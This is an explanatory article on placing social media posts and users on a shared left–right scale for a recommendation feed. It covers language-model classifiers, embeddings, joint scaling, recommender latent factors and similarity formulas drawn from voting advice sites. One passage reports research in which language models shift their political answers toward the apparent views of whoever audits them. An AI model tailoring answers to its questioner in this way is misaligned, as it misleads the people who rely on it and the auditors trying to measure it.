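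The scheme usefully separates "moderate" from "unclear". Cao and colleagues' "neutral" label covers posts that merely inform, posts that are ambiguous and posts with too few clues. But the four labels can't show degree, so a mild call for tax cuts and an extreme one are both labelled right-leaning. The labels also don't record which issue a post is about.

Examples in the supplement show how blurry the categories are. One post describes staff updating their CVs after NASA decided to shut down a space telescope. The model classed it as not sociopolitical, though many people would call a government agency's cuts political. The posts that the Google tool rated as toxic include a delighted, heavily profane one praising a software update, so a toxic rating doesn't always mean that a post is hostile.

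### Training a model on expert labels

Researchers can *fine-tune* a model instead of describing the task in a prompt. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on thousands of labelled examples until its output matches the labels. The economist Luca Braghieri and co-authors used a fine-tuned model to measure the slant of news articles.

Haroon and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on each of their three collections. At least three experts from across the political spectrum had rated each Ad Fontes article from −42 to +42, and the researchers labeled scores below −14 "liberal" and scores above +14 "conservative". Using only titles, the fine-tuned model matched 57% of the labels for videos and 52% for AllSides articles, but only 35% for Ad Fontes articles, barely better than guessing. It did slightly better than GPT-4o on AllSides and much worse on Ad Fontes, despite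 a training set of more than 33,000 articles.

A fine-tuned model can also learn patterns in its training data that don't hold elsewhere. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, found that existing models performed poorly on kinds of text they hadn't been trained on. They combined 12 datasets of political leaning and tested models on datasets left out of the training. This is a more realistic test for models that will rate posts in a feed, where news headlines are mixed with jokes and arguments.

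### Projecting a post onto a left–right direction

Another method needs no labels on individual posts. It uses a *text embedding*, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in space. If left-wing and right-wing posts fall in different regions of that space, the line from one region to the other gives a left–right direction, and a post's score is how far along that direction it lies.

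Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, built such a direction from about 1.3 million posts on Bluesky and Truth Social. They sorted the posts into 36 clusters and labelled each cluster by the AllSides ratings of the news sites its posts linked to. They then picked the four pairs of left and right clusters whose content was most alike. If r and l are the centres of the right and left clusters in a pair, the direction d is the average of r − l over the four pairs. A post with embedding e gets the score:

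s = e · d

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With one pair and only two numbers per embedding, r = (0.8, 0.6) and l = (0.6, 0.8) give d = (0.2, −0.2). A post at (1, 0) scores 0.2, which puts it on the right, and a post at (0, 1) scores −0.2, which puts it on the left.

Ameen and Healey compared the scores of posts that linked to news with the ratings of the sites they linked to. The correlation was 0.365 on Bluesky and Truth Social and 0.193 on X, which wasn't used to develop the method. The site's rating therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in scores on Bluesky and Truth Social and about 4% on X. The comparison is rough because people also link to articles they hate, but it gives little reason to trust the score of any single post. Averages over thousands of posts may be more informative.

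Some of the errors probably occur because the direction captures topic as well as politics. In one of the four pairs, the left cluster contained criticism of Joe Biden over Israel, while the right cluster was full of outrage about the border. A post welcoming immigrants might therefore score to the right simply because it mentions the border. Bluesky posts that mentioned Biden scored near zero or slightly to the right during the summer of 2024. Ameen and Healey attribute this to fading enthusiasm for Biden on the left, which is plausible, but a left-wing user who is fed up with Biden hasn't become more conservative.

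### Five hard posts

Many posts in a feed are harder to rate than a plain statement of opinion. The sarcastic post below is an example from Sucu and colleagues, and the other four are invented.

| Post | Likely mistake | Rating the feed needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, another tax cut for the rich—just what we needed!" | Taxes +1 | Taxes below 0 |
| A quoted call for large tax cuts, with the comment "Read this nonsense" | Taxes +2 | Taxes below 0 |
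| A cartoon of a politician drowning in melted ice, with no words | No rating | Climate below 0 |
| "The Senate has passed the tax bill by 52 votes to 48" | Taxes 0 | Blank |
| A demand for large tax cuts and far more immigration | Overall 0 | Taxes +2, immigration −2 |

A model that takes sarcasm literally puts a post on the wrong political side, which is worse than misjudging how strong its position is. *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* describes a post about a political figure that several human readers recognized as sarcastic but the models treated as ordinary political criticism. This is only one case, from a task about misinformation, but it is consistent with the concern that models miss sarcasm. Telling the model who wrote the post would help, though it may then start rating the author instead of the post.

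Researchers mostly avoid the quotation problem by leaving out posts that might raise it. Osman and colleagues dropped reposts because a politician may share a post to endorse it or to ridicule it. They also dropped posts with links or mentions of other users, since those may depend on context the model doesn't have. Together these rules removed just over half of the 108,125 posts collected. Cao and colleagues also left out reposts, replies and quotations. The published accuracy figures are therefore a poor guide to how well models handle a large part of what people see in a real feed. At the least, a model's input needs to mark which words are quoted and which are the user's own. If they are embedded together, the projection will mostly reflect the quoted text.

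Methods that use only text can't rate the cartoon. When Haroon and colleagues gave GPT-4o the thumbnail images of videos along with their titles, its accuracy fell from 64% to 35%. A current model might well do better, but someone would have to test it.

The news report addresses taxes without taking a side. Its rating should be blank, because a 0 would mean that it argues for a middle position, as the Wire's posts do. Haroon and colleagues' prompt told the model to label titles with no ideological content as neutral, so they get the same label as titles that argue for a middle position. Stray and colleagues' "not applicable" option separates the two.

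The fifth post combines two of Ana's strongest views, on taxes and immigration, so it needs a separate rating for each issue, as her profile does. Cao and colleagues assigned only one issue to each post, so their method would have missed one of the two.

### The same words under a different name

The name attached to a post can change the rating even when the words stay the same. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, tested a closely related effect with 1,075 X posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, Pedro Sánchez on the centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo on the centre-right and Santiago Abascal on the radical right. They removed the leaders' names from the posts and presented every post four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name. The language model gpt-oss-20b simulated the readers, 791 invented people, from written descriptions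 of their lives and values. Each reader supported a post (+1), rejected it (−1) or was neutral (0).

Adding Sánchez's or Feijóo's name lowered average support by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19, although 65% to 70% of the answers didn't change. Among the invented readers on the left, support fell most with Abascal's name (−0.29) and least with Sánchez's (−0.05). Among those on the right, it fell most with Sánchez's (−0.13) and least with Feijóo's (−0.05). Support for posts about corruption fell with every name.

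The experiment measured whether imagined readers liked a post, not where a model would place it between left and right. It also used only one model. Some of the false attributions made little sense, since a post that speaks for the government could plausibly come only from Sánchez. At least 46% of the posts were implausible under one name or another.

Other studies tested tasks closer to rating. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) had models judge whether statements were positive or negative, with and without the name of an Austrian party. Models rated the same statement more positively when it was attributed to the Greens or the centre-left party, and more negatively when it was attributed to the centre-right or far-right party. Human coders in an earlier study had reacted only to the parties at the two extremes. Yeste and colleagues also cite research by Park and Kim, who found that adding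 an outlet's name to an unchanged article shifts a model's rating of the article's bias towards the outlet's reputation.

Haroon and colleagues also found that GPT-4o rated a title about Donald Trump's political prospects as neutral, but as liberal when given CNN as the video's source. So a feed that scores sources separately should hide the source's name while it rates the post. The drawback is that some posts are recognisable as jokes only from the account that published them.

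### Political bias in the rating model

A model's political opinions can affect how it rates posts, though they don't have to, since a left-wing person can correctly recognise a right-wing post. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) notes that language models usually lean left-liberal and argues that this can make their judgements differ from those of annotators who hold other views.

Even the lean is hard to measure. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models survey questions while changing who appeared to be asking. As the asker seemed more Republican, fewer of the answers were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans'. The answers changed a lot when the asker was presented as a researcher from the conservative Heritage Foundation, but little when the asker was from the liberal Center for American Progress. Ratings of posts may be affected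 in the same way, so it seems wise to leave any mention of the researcher out of the prompt.

Fine-tuning on human labels can bring in the labellers' politics. *High risk of political bias in black box emotion inference models* found that a model trained to detect emotion treated politicians differently, probably because the annotators had, despite instructions to judge only the text. Removing training examples that mentioned politicians reduced the bias considerably.

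To check the model's ratings, a designer can have left-wing and right-wing people rate the same posts. Suppose a post calls for a modest tax cut, and left-wing raters give it +1.6 on average, right-wing raters +0.6, and the model +1.5. One post is not enough to judge the model, but if its ratings are close to the left-wing raters' on hundreds of posts, they reflect a left-wing view of the political scale. The designer could then change the prompt or adjust the scores.

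This check has to compare the ratings themselves, because a correlation can fail to show the bias at all. If people rate three posts −1, 0 and +1 and the model rates them −2, −1 and 0, the correlation is 1, even though every model rating is one point too far left.

Using raters from both sides still doesn't settle where the post belongs. The midpoint of the two groups' ratings, +1.1, is the designer's compromise, and possibly one that neither group thinks is right. Both groups may also miss the same joke. If the raters are all committed partisans, the check doesn't show how people with Ana's mix of views read the post. A model that passes a test on original, text-only posts may still fail on the quotations and cartoons that the test left out.

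## Putting users and posts on one scale

A user's score of +1 on taxes comes from a survey, while a post's +1 comes from a rater, either a person or a language model. A feed that subtracts one score from the other treats the two scales as having the same midpoint and step size, but there is no particular reason they should.

### A shifted zero and a stretched scale

Suppose the survey labels its points on taxes, so that 0 is "leave them as they are", +1 is "a modest cut" and +2 is "large cuts". The raters never see these labels. Most of the posts they read call for tax cuts, so they see a modest cut as the middle position and rate it 0. The raters' 0 therefore corresponds to the survey's +1. To match Ben, who is at 0 on the survey, the feed picks posts rated 0, which all argue for a modest tax cut that he doesn't want. The posts he would agree with are rated −1, so the feed ranks them lower,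 as if they were left-wing.

The raters' scale can also have the same midpoint as the survey's but a different step size. If raters have read posts demanding the abolition of income tax, they may reserve +2 for those and give +1 to a call for large cuts. One step on their scale then covers two on the survey's. Ben, who is at the midpoint, still gets correct matches, but Dan, who wants a modest cut, gets posts calling for large ones.

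| Survey answer on taxes | Real position of the "perfect match", zero shifted by one | Real position of the "perfect match", scale stretched by two |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 (Ben) | +1 | 0 |
| +1 (Dan) | +2 | +2 |
| +2 (Ana, Cara) | +3, off the survey's scale | +4, off the survey's scale |

Because one step on the raters' scale covers more than one step on the survey's, people on both sides get posts more extreme than their own views. The cause is a mismatch of units, though an outsider might conclude that the company had built the feed to radicalise its users. If a step on the raters' scale covered less than one on the survey's, people would instead get posts closer to the middle than their own views.

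Both errors fit into one formula, which Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013), in *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, use to compare politicians with voters:

survey position = δ₁ + δ₂ × rating

δ₁ is the shift and δ₂ is the stretch. They are 1 and 1 in the first example and 0 and 2 in the second. A designer who knew both numbers could convert every rating. A high correlation between the scales doesn't reveal them, because neither a shift nor a stretch changes a correlation. Achen raised this objection in 1978 against a famous study of representation in Congress, since legislators' positions could vary with their constituents' positions from district to district and still be far from them.

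As with latent scores, the scale's zero point can depend on who else is in the data. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a news recommender that measures each user's partisanship relative to a larger sample of people. A typical conservative would therefore score in the middle if the sample were conservative news readers, but on the right if it were national.

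### Giving users and raters something in common

The easiest remedy is to ask users and raters the same questions. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), a study of a news recommender, did part of this. Its American participants said how far they agreed with statements about 11 political topics, which were also the main topic labels on the articles. A user's score and an article's score therefore concern the same issue, but zero can still mean a different position on each scale. To fix that, users and raters also need the same answer options. If each point on the scale names a policy, as in Broockman's survey, a rater can pick the listed policy that a post argues for and rely much less on their own idea of the middle.

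Putting users and posts on one scale assumes that users answering for themselves and raters judging posts use the answer options in the same way, which may not be true. For example, someone who would settle for a modest tax cut may well post a demand for a large one, and the rater sees only the demand.

Survey respondents can also place some posts on the scale themselves, which lets the designer correct for differences in how they use it. Suppose everyone places the same two posts, and the average placements are −1 and +1. If one respondent puts them at 0 and +2, that person's numbers run one step too high, so the designer subtracts one from all of them, including the respondent's own position. If another respondent puts them at −2 and +2, the designer halves that person's numbers.

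*Bayesian Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* develops a statistical version of this correction, with parties and candidates in place of posts. When the researchers applied it to American surveys, they found that people's raw self-placements understate how polarised the electorate is. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* also relies on common reference points. It compares 11,245 people from 18 Latin American countries by their ratings of leaders known throughout the region, including Fidel Castro, Hugo Chávez and Barack Obama.

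This correction assumes that people misplace themselves on the scale in the same way they misplace posts, and that their placements of the same post differ only because each person shifts and stretches the scale. A sarcastic post that half the respondents take literally would violate the second assumption, so the reference posts should state their views plainly.

### Estimating positions from shared links

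Joint scaling uses records of behaviour, usually whom people follow or which links they share, so it needs no raters or survey. It assumes that people mostly share things close to their own views. If they do, the pattern of sharing gives positions for the people and the content at the same time.

In *News Sharing on Social Media* (2024), Eady, Bonneau and colleagues built such a model from links on Twitter. They collected the posts of 699 American political figures, mostly members of Congress, and of 10,000 ordinary users who followed at least one politician. They counted how often each account linked to each of 220 national news sites. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, shared 464 stories from Fox News and one from HuffPost. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat, shared two from Fox News and 65 from the *Washington Post*. Like the studies that dropped quotations, this one left out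 links inside quoted posts, which made up 26% of the ordinary users' links.

The model's expected number of shares is:

expected shares = exp(a + g − (θ − ζ)²)

Here a is how much news the user shares in general, g is how popular the site is, θ is the user's position and ζ is the site's. If a + g = 2, a user at the site's position shares about 7.4 of its stories, a user one unit away shares 2.7, and a user two units away shares 0.14. The g term separates a site's popularity from its politics, since people of all views link to the biggest newspapers. A computer then searches for the positions that best fit the counts, without anyone labeling sites as left or right beforehand.

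Because θ and ζ appear in the same subtraction, they share a scale. The data don't determine the scale's zero or direction, because adding five to every user and every site, or swapping left and right, leaves the distances unchanged. Eady and colleagues centre the sites on zero and flip the scale if necessary so that conservatives have the higher numbers. A 0 therefore means something close to the average site on their list, and adding 20 right-wing sites to the list would shift everybody's position to the left.

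The researchers checked the results by comparing politicians' positions with a standard score based on their votes in Congress, and found a correlation of 0.96. Much of that comes from telling Republicans from Democrats, which is easy. Within each party, the correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.76. Where the two measures disagree, the new one is sometimes more plausible. The voting score places Ocasio-Cortez and three of her allies near the centre of the Democratic Party, while the links they share place them to the left of 99% of Congress, where most observers would put them.

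For ordinary users, the check used a 2016 survey whose respondents had given their Twitter names. Positions from shared links correlated at 0.73 on average with the respondents' issue answers, self-placement and strength of party attachment, while those survey measures correlated with one another at only 0.64. The result is impressive, but it covers just 481 people, because nearly two-thirds of the respondents who had tweeted at all had shared fewer than five news stories. A feed using this method would have no position for most of its quieter users. Achen's objection also applies to this check, since the correlations would be just as high if every user were placed one step too far right.

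Where users appear on the scale relative to politicians depends on which behaviour is used to build it. When Eady and colleagues used links, a large group of ordinary users came out to the left of every member of Congress. An older method, based on which politicians people follow, put many Democratic legislators to the left of the typical left-wing user, even though the users were the same. Since the methods disagree on whether left-wing users are more or less left-wing than their representatives, a feed shouldn't rely on either for fine distinctions between a user and a post.

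### Positions for single stories

A feed needs a position for each post, and joint scaling can estimate this too if enough people have shared the post. Paudel and Bernstein (2021), in *Random Walks with Erasure*, estimated positions for users, politicians and individual links from what users shared around particular political events, such as Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU. They then treated a user and a link as politically similar if their positions were close.

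Placing each link on the scale separately shows differences that a single position for the whole outlet would hide. The *Daily Telegraph* supported leaving the EU, and Leave supporters shared its article "Britain remains a great country with a great future". But Remain supporters shared its report that Nigel Farage, a prominent Leave campaigner, had called the promise of £350 million for the health service a mistake.

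The Farage story also shows the limits of inferring a story's position from its audience. The report presumably attracted Remain supporters because it embarrassed the other side, and it may not have argued for staying in the EU. A position inferred from sharing reflects which camp finds a story useful, which can differ from the story's stance. A new post has no position until people share it.

### Warnings from political science

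Political scientists have argued about joint scaling mainly because they want to know whether politicians represent voters, and that also requires putting two groups on one scale. The usual method relies on *bridging items*, which are questions that both groups have answered. In one survey that Lewis and Tausanovitch re-examined, members of the public read short descriptions of real Senate bills, such as one requiring child safety locks on guns, and said how they would vote. The researchers then treated the respondents' answers and the senators' votes as answers to the same question.

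The method assumes that a senator and a voter with the same politics would be equally likely to say yes to a bridging item. With only one such item, nobody can test this, because some shift and stretch will always account for the difference between the groups. With several, each item implies a shift and stretch, and these should agree if the assumption holds.

Bridging items did not work the same way for legislators and the public in either dataset that Lewis and Tausanovitch tested. In the first, a model that treated the items as identical for both groups correctly predicted 81.4% of senators' votes on them, compared with 88.3% for a model that let the items work differently for each group. Predictions for the public barely changed, probably because survey respondents far outnumbered senators and the joint model mainly fitted the larger group. The second dataset, which covered both chambers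 of Congress, gave almost the same result.

The error matters for distances. In the first dataset, moving all the senators by half a standard deviation, or nearly doubling their spread, would worsen the fit about as much as the bridging assumption already did. Anyone who accepts the assumption would have to accept those other placements too.

Voters and senators may judge the same bill under very different conditions. A voter makes a snap judgement about a few bullet points, while a senator has to consider staff, lobbyists and party colleagues, and the bill may contain much that the bullet points leave out. People who write posts and people who fill in surveys may differ in a similar way.

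Jessee (2016), who had collected the first of those datasets, also concluded in *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites* that the standard method can produce misleading estimates, but proposed repairing it. The repaired model shows how far the results depend on each assumption and lets researchers put restrictions on the left–right dimension. Other models sort people into groups that answer questions in the same way and compare positions only within each group. That is more cautious but not much use to a feed if users and posts end up in different groups.

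Shared links avoid part of the problem, because a senator and a voter who link to Fox News have done the same thing, though perhaps for different reasons. Eady and colleagues found that politicians in uncompetitive districts were more likely to share polarised news, so a senator facing a close election may look more moderate than she is. This is less of a problem for a feed, because its designers can fit the model to ordinary users alone.

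### Scales that recommenders learn by themselves

Many platforms already have something like a joint scale, though they didn't set out to build one. A common type of recommender uses *matrix factorisation*, which starts from a table of which users have engaged with which items. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, without anyone deciding in advance what the numbers represent. The computer adjusts them until the dot product of a user's list and an item's list (matching numbers multiplied, then added) is close to the entry in the table. If a user has the list (2, 0) and two news sites have (1.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 3), the sites score 3.0 and 0.2, so the first ranks higher.

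In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) tested whether the numbers a recommender learns about users and websites would reflect politics. They trained a recommender on 23.5 million links posted by about 40,000 French Twitter users to predict which websites each user would share. It assigned each user and website a list of 12 numbers. The recommender worked reasonably well, with an accuracy score of 0.35, compared with about 0.0001 for guessing.

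The researchers already had left–right estimates for the users, based on which politicians they followed, and the recommender had never received these. Two of the 12 numbers varied strongly with politics, one rising as users were further left and the other as they were further right. For users at each point on the left–right scale, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations their average on each number was from the average for all users. Averaged over the whole scale, the gaps for these two numbers were 0.59 and 0.94. No number had a gap above 0.16 for age or 0.14 for gender. A separate classification of French media showed the same pattern, with left-wing outlets high on one of the two numbers and right-wing outlets high on the other.

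The recommender scored left-wing and right-wing taste separately instead of placing users on a single left–right scale, so a user could score low on both. A designer who wanted one position per user would have to decide how to combine the two scores.

Next, the researchers gradually shrank the two political numbers to zero and recalculated everyone's recommendations. Accuracy fell by 0.02 to 0.11, depending on the group. They call the loss marginal, though the 0.11 drop for far-left users looks fairly large beside an overall score of 0.35. All groups received more centrist sites. The political range of their recommendations also narrowed, because most users had been getting a mix of partisan and mainstream sites and the change removed the partisan ones.

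The experiment used a small, home-made recommender, while *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) studied X's own. Over 16 months, 682 French volunteers let a browser extension record more than 2.5 million of X's "Who to follow" suggestions. The researchers knew from X's publications that the system gives each account a list of 256 numbers, and they searched for the lists that best explained the suggestions. They then treated each list as a point in a 256-dimensional space and found the direction that best matched accounts' left–right positions, with a correlation of 0.887. The best direction for age had a correlation of 0.562.

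This is strong evidence that X's system sorts accounts by politics, although 0.887 is probably too high. The researchers reconstructed the lists partly from data on who follows whom, and the left–right positions also came from that kind of data, so some of the agreement was built in. The experiment with the home-made recommender largely avoids this problem because the recommender trained on shared links.

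Removing the political direction made suggested accounts more politically varied, the opposite of its effect in the earlier experiment, while their topics stayed much the same. The results may differ because, without politics, the website recommender fell back on a few mainstream outlets, while the account recommender still had thousands of people to choose from. Whatever the reason, a platform can't assume that deleting the political part of its model will broaden what users see.

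Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also point out that a recommender can process political opinions, which the GDPR restricts, without anyone asking for it or noticing.

### When the data don't fix the zero

A learned scale also has a mathematical problem that more data won't solve. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, examine it in Community Notes, the system in which volunteers on X write and rate fact-checking notes. The model behind it assumes that a rating has two parts:

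rating = q + u × v

Here q is the note's quality, u is the reviewer's politics and v is the note's political lean. Reviewers give higher ratings to notes that match their politics. X wants to show notes with a high q, which people should find good whatever their politics.

Take a left-leaning note A with q = 0.8 and v = −1, and a right-leaning note B with q = 0.6 and v = +1. Three reviewers sit at −0.5, 0 and 2. Now move the zero one step to the right, so that the reviewer who used to be at 1 would count as neutral, and adjust the qualities to compensate:

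| | Original zero | Zero moved by one |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' positions | −0.5, 0, 2 | −1.5, −1, 1 |
| Quality of note A | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Quality of note B | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ratings of note A | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 | 1.3, 0.8, −1.2 |
| Ratings of note B | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 | 0.1, 0.6, 2.6 |

Every rating stays the same, but note B is now the better one. Gamba and colleagues prove that no method can recover the true order from the ratings alone, since the same ratings are consistent with both orders.

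The real software still produces an answer because its training penalises large numbers. This penalty favours solutions that centre the reviewers' positions near zero, so the zero moves part of the way towards the average reviewer, and notes that lean in that reviewer's direction look better than they are. In simulations where the average reviewer sat at 2, the zero moved to between 0.72 and 0.78. The proof covers a simplified version of Community Notes, and the researchers haven't tested the result on X's real ratings.

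A similarity feed would face a related problem with scale. In this model, doubling every user's position and halving every post's leaves all the products, and so the recommender's predictions, unchanged. Suppose a user is at 1 and two posts are at 1 and 2, so the first post matches exactly. After rescaling, the user is at 2 and the posts are at 0.5 and 1, so the second post is now closer. A designer who measures distances between positions taken from such a recommender is therefore relying on whatever scales training happened to produce.

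The distance model of Eady and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, because stretching its scale would change the expected number of shares. In a multiplying model, the missing information has to come from outside the ratings. For Community Notes, Gamba and colleagues suggest examples labelled by experts, or signs of quality such as whether a note cites its sources. For a feed, the natural choice would be a few hundred surveyed users and a few hundred hand-rated posts, provided that 0 means the same position in the survey as in the hand ratings.

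## How close is a post to a user? Similarity formulas and missing issues

Once a user's +1 on taxes and a post's +1 stand for the same policy, a feed needs a formula to turn the two numbers into a similarity score. Designers can choose from several formulas, which can rank the same posts differently.

### Four formulas

The simplest formula starts from distance. If u is the user's position on an issue and p is the post's, then on a scale from −2 to +2:

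similarity = 1 − |u − p|/4

The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, and 4 is the largest difference possible. A post at the user's own position scores 1. For a user at one end of the scale, a post at the other end scores 0.

The *dot product*, also used in matrix factorisation, is u × p for one issue and the sum of these products for several. Two strong positions on the same side give a large positive number, and positions on opposite sides give a negative one.

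The *cosine* divides the dot product by the lengths of the two lists of positions:

cosine = (u · p) / (‖u‖ × ‖p‖)

The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared positions. Dividing by the lengths removes the strength of the views and leaves their direction, so the result lies between −1 and 1. On a single issue, the score is 1 if the user and the post are on the same side of zero and −1 if they are on opposite sides. If either is at 0, the formula divides by zero, so Ben never gets a cosine score.

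The last formula is the share of issues on which the user and the post agree. The designer has to define agreement, and here it means that both are on the same side of zero or both are at zero.

Dan, who is at +1 on taxes, would get these scores for four posts:

| Post's position on taxes | Distance formula | Dot product | Cosine | Share agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.25 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0 | none | 0 |
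| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +2 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The distance formula ranks the modest tax cut first, because that is what Dan wants. The dot product ranks the large cut first. The cosine and the share agreed give the two cuts the same score. The distance formula also gives the same score to leaving taxes alone and cutting them heavily, though Dan may not see those as equally good.

The dot product ranks the +2 post first for anyone to the right of zero, so Dan and Cara would see tax posts in the same order. It also depends on where zero is. Suppose a designer moves the zero of both scales to "a modest cut". Dan is now at 0, and the posts at +1 and +2 move to 0 and +1. The distances stay the same, but Dan's dot product with every post is now 0. The distance formula only needs users and posts to share a zero, while the dot product and the cosine also need that zero to be a neutral position.

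### Nearest or most forceful?

Political scientists have had much the same disagreement about elections. In *proximity* theory, which goes back to Anthony Downs in the 1950s, people vote for the party nearest to them, so Dan would choose a party that offers a modest tax cut. In *directional* theory, which George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald proposed in 1989, most voters have only a general sense of which side they are on and how strongly they feel. They like parties that take their side forcefully, so Dan would choose the party at +2. The basic version scores parties with the dot product, and Rabinowitz and Macdonald added a limit beyond which voters find a party too extreme.

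The theories are hard to tell apart because they often make the same prediction. If the parties are at −2 and +2, both predict that Dan will choose the party at +2.

Distance is the natural measure if a feed's score is meant to show how close a post's demands are to the user's own. The dot product may be better at predicting which post Dan would cheer for, but a feed built for that purpose could predict his likes directly.

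EUVox, a 2014 website that matched voters with parties, averaged a distance measure and a directional one. With that formula, someone in Dan's position is closest to the party at +1, then the one at +2, then the one at 0. This seems a sensible way to break the tie in the distance column.

### One number or one per issue

A formula can use only the positions that a profile contains. Suppose a post calling for large tax cuts is at +2. If profiles store only an average, Ana and Ben are both at 0, so both score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. If profiles store one number per issue, Ana is at +2 on taxes and scores 1, while Ben is at 0 on taxes and still scores 0.5.

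A single number can also make a match look too good. A post that demands large tax cuts and far more immigration averages 0, so it gets a perfect 1 for both Ana and Ben. Comparing issue by issue gives Ana 1 and Ben 0.5. For a post that raises several issues, the issue-by-issue score is an average:

similarity = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n

Each s is the distance score on one issue, and n is the number of issues in the post on which the profile has an answer.

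### What voting advice websites show about the choice of formula

For about 30 years, voting advice websites have ranked parties or candidates by how closely their answers to a questionnaire match the user's. In Germany, people used the Wahl-O-Mat almost 26 million times in 2025. Switzerland's main site, Smartvote, has up to 75 questions, and about a fifth of eligible voters used it in 2023.

The sites use different formulas. The Wahl-O-Mat adds up the differences between the user's answers and the party's. Smartvote squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root, which gives the straight-line distance. The Dutch StemWijzer counts identical answers. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) recalculated StemWijzer's advice from users' real answers and found that most users would have received different advice under another model.

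*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) compares each party's share of the top recommendations under seven formulas, using the answers of 485,838 Smartvote users and 4,983 candidates from the 2023 Swiss election. The Centre, a middle-of-the-road party, got 21.9% under Smartvote's current formula and 13.1% under the one Smartvote used until 2010. The left-wing Social Democrats got 14.8% under the current formula and 21.8% under the old one. The Greens had the widest gap, with 12.3% under the current formula and 23.3% under another that none of the websites listed in the paper uses.

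Squaring explains much of the Centre's advantage. Cara is at +2 on all four issues. Suppose one candidate answers +2, +2, +2 and −2, and another answers +1, +1, +1 and −1. Both are on her side on three of the four issues.

| Formula | Strong candidate | Mild candidate | Closer to Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences | 4 | 6 | Strong |
| Straight-line distance | 4 | 3.5 | Mild |
| Dot product | 8 | 4 | Strong |
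| Cosine | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Share agreed | 0.75 | 0.75 | Tie |

The strong candidate has one big disagreement of 4 points, which becomes 16 when squared. The mild candidate has four disagreements of 1, 1, 1 and 3 points, and their squares add up to 12. Squaring therefore favours candidates who avoid big disagreements, usually those who never say anything strongly.

A party could exploit this by giving milder answers. When Berdoz and colleagues softened all of a party's answers, for example from "yes" to "rather yes", its visibility rose by 207% on average under straight-line distance and by 46% under the sum of differences. It fell by 27% under a measure based on the angle between the lists, which ranks candidates in the same order as the cosine. A feed that used straight-line distance across several issues would favour mild accounts in the same way. With only one issue the problem disappears,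 because the straight-line distance is then the difference between the two positions.

The researchers checked how often each formula's top recommendation was the party the voter said they preferred. The rate was 41.8% for the sum of differences, 41.0% for the straight-line distance, 40.2% for the angle and 35.7% for the count of identical answers. The first three formulas recommend noticeably different parties but scored within two points of each other, so a designer couldn't choose among them by accuracy. The test also assumes that voters know which party represents them best, which is partly what the websites are supposed to tell them.

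### Choosing the questions

The list of questions affects the result at least as much. Berdoz and colleagues could raise a party's visibility by up to 261% by picking the questions that suited it best. In the canton of St. Gallen, the twelve most helpful questions increased the Greens' visibility by 120%.

A question list can also give some views too much weight by accident. Asking a question and then its opposite doubles its weight, and some Smartvote questions nearly do this, with answers that correlate at about 0.8. If a feed's survey had three questions on immigration and one on taxes, and the feed averaged all four answers equally, immigration would count three times as much as taxes. Averaging within each issue first fixes that, but the result still depends on which issues are included. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) says the mathematical study of such choices has only recently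 begun.

Smartvote lets users weight each question by 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on how much it matters to them. The choice of these numbers has political effects. When the researchers replaced them with more extreme weights, parties on the left and right gained, while milder weights helped the centre. A feed that let users mark an issue as important would face the same problem, since someone has to decide whether "important" means twice the weight or ten times.

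### When the profile has no answer

A profile can lack an answer because the survey left the issue out or because the user skipped the question. About 76% of Smartvote users leave some questions unanswered, and 34% answer fewer than 30 of the 75, according to *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose Ana skipped the immigration question. Her real view is −2, so a post calling for far more immigration should score 1 and a post calling for far less should score 0. A designer can handle the missing answer in four ways. For the last row of the table, suppose that people with Ana's views on the other issues tend to want somewhat less immigration.

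| Response | Ana's assumed position | Score for "far more" | Score for "far less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no score | none | none | none |
| Assume she is neutral | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Use her average on the other three issues | +0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Predict from correlated issues | +1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Giving no score is the most honest response, but the feed still has to rank the post. If it treats a missing score as 0, posts on that issue rank last, and Ana's feed will cover only the subjects the survey asked about. If a post raises several issues, the feed can drop the missing one and average the others, much as Smartvote gives unanswered questions a weight of 0. But a post demanding large tax cuts and far less immigration would then score 1 for Ana, when its real score is 0.5.

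Treating a skipped question as neutral assigns the user an opinion they never gave. The feed treats Ana, who left the immigration question blank, the same as Ben, who thought about it and chose 0, and it gives a perfect score to posts that would leave immigration as it is. People who skip many questions would get a centrist feed without ever having said they were centrists.

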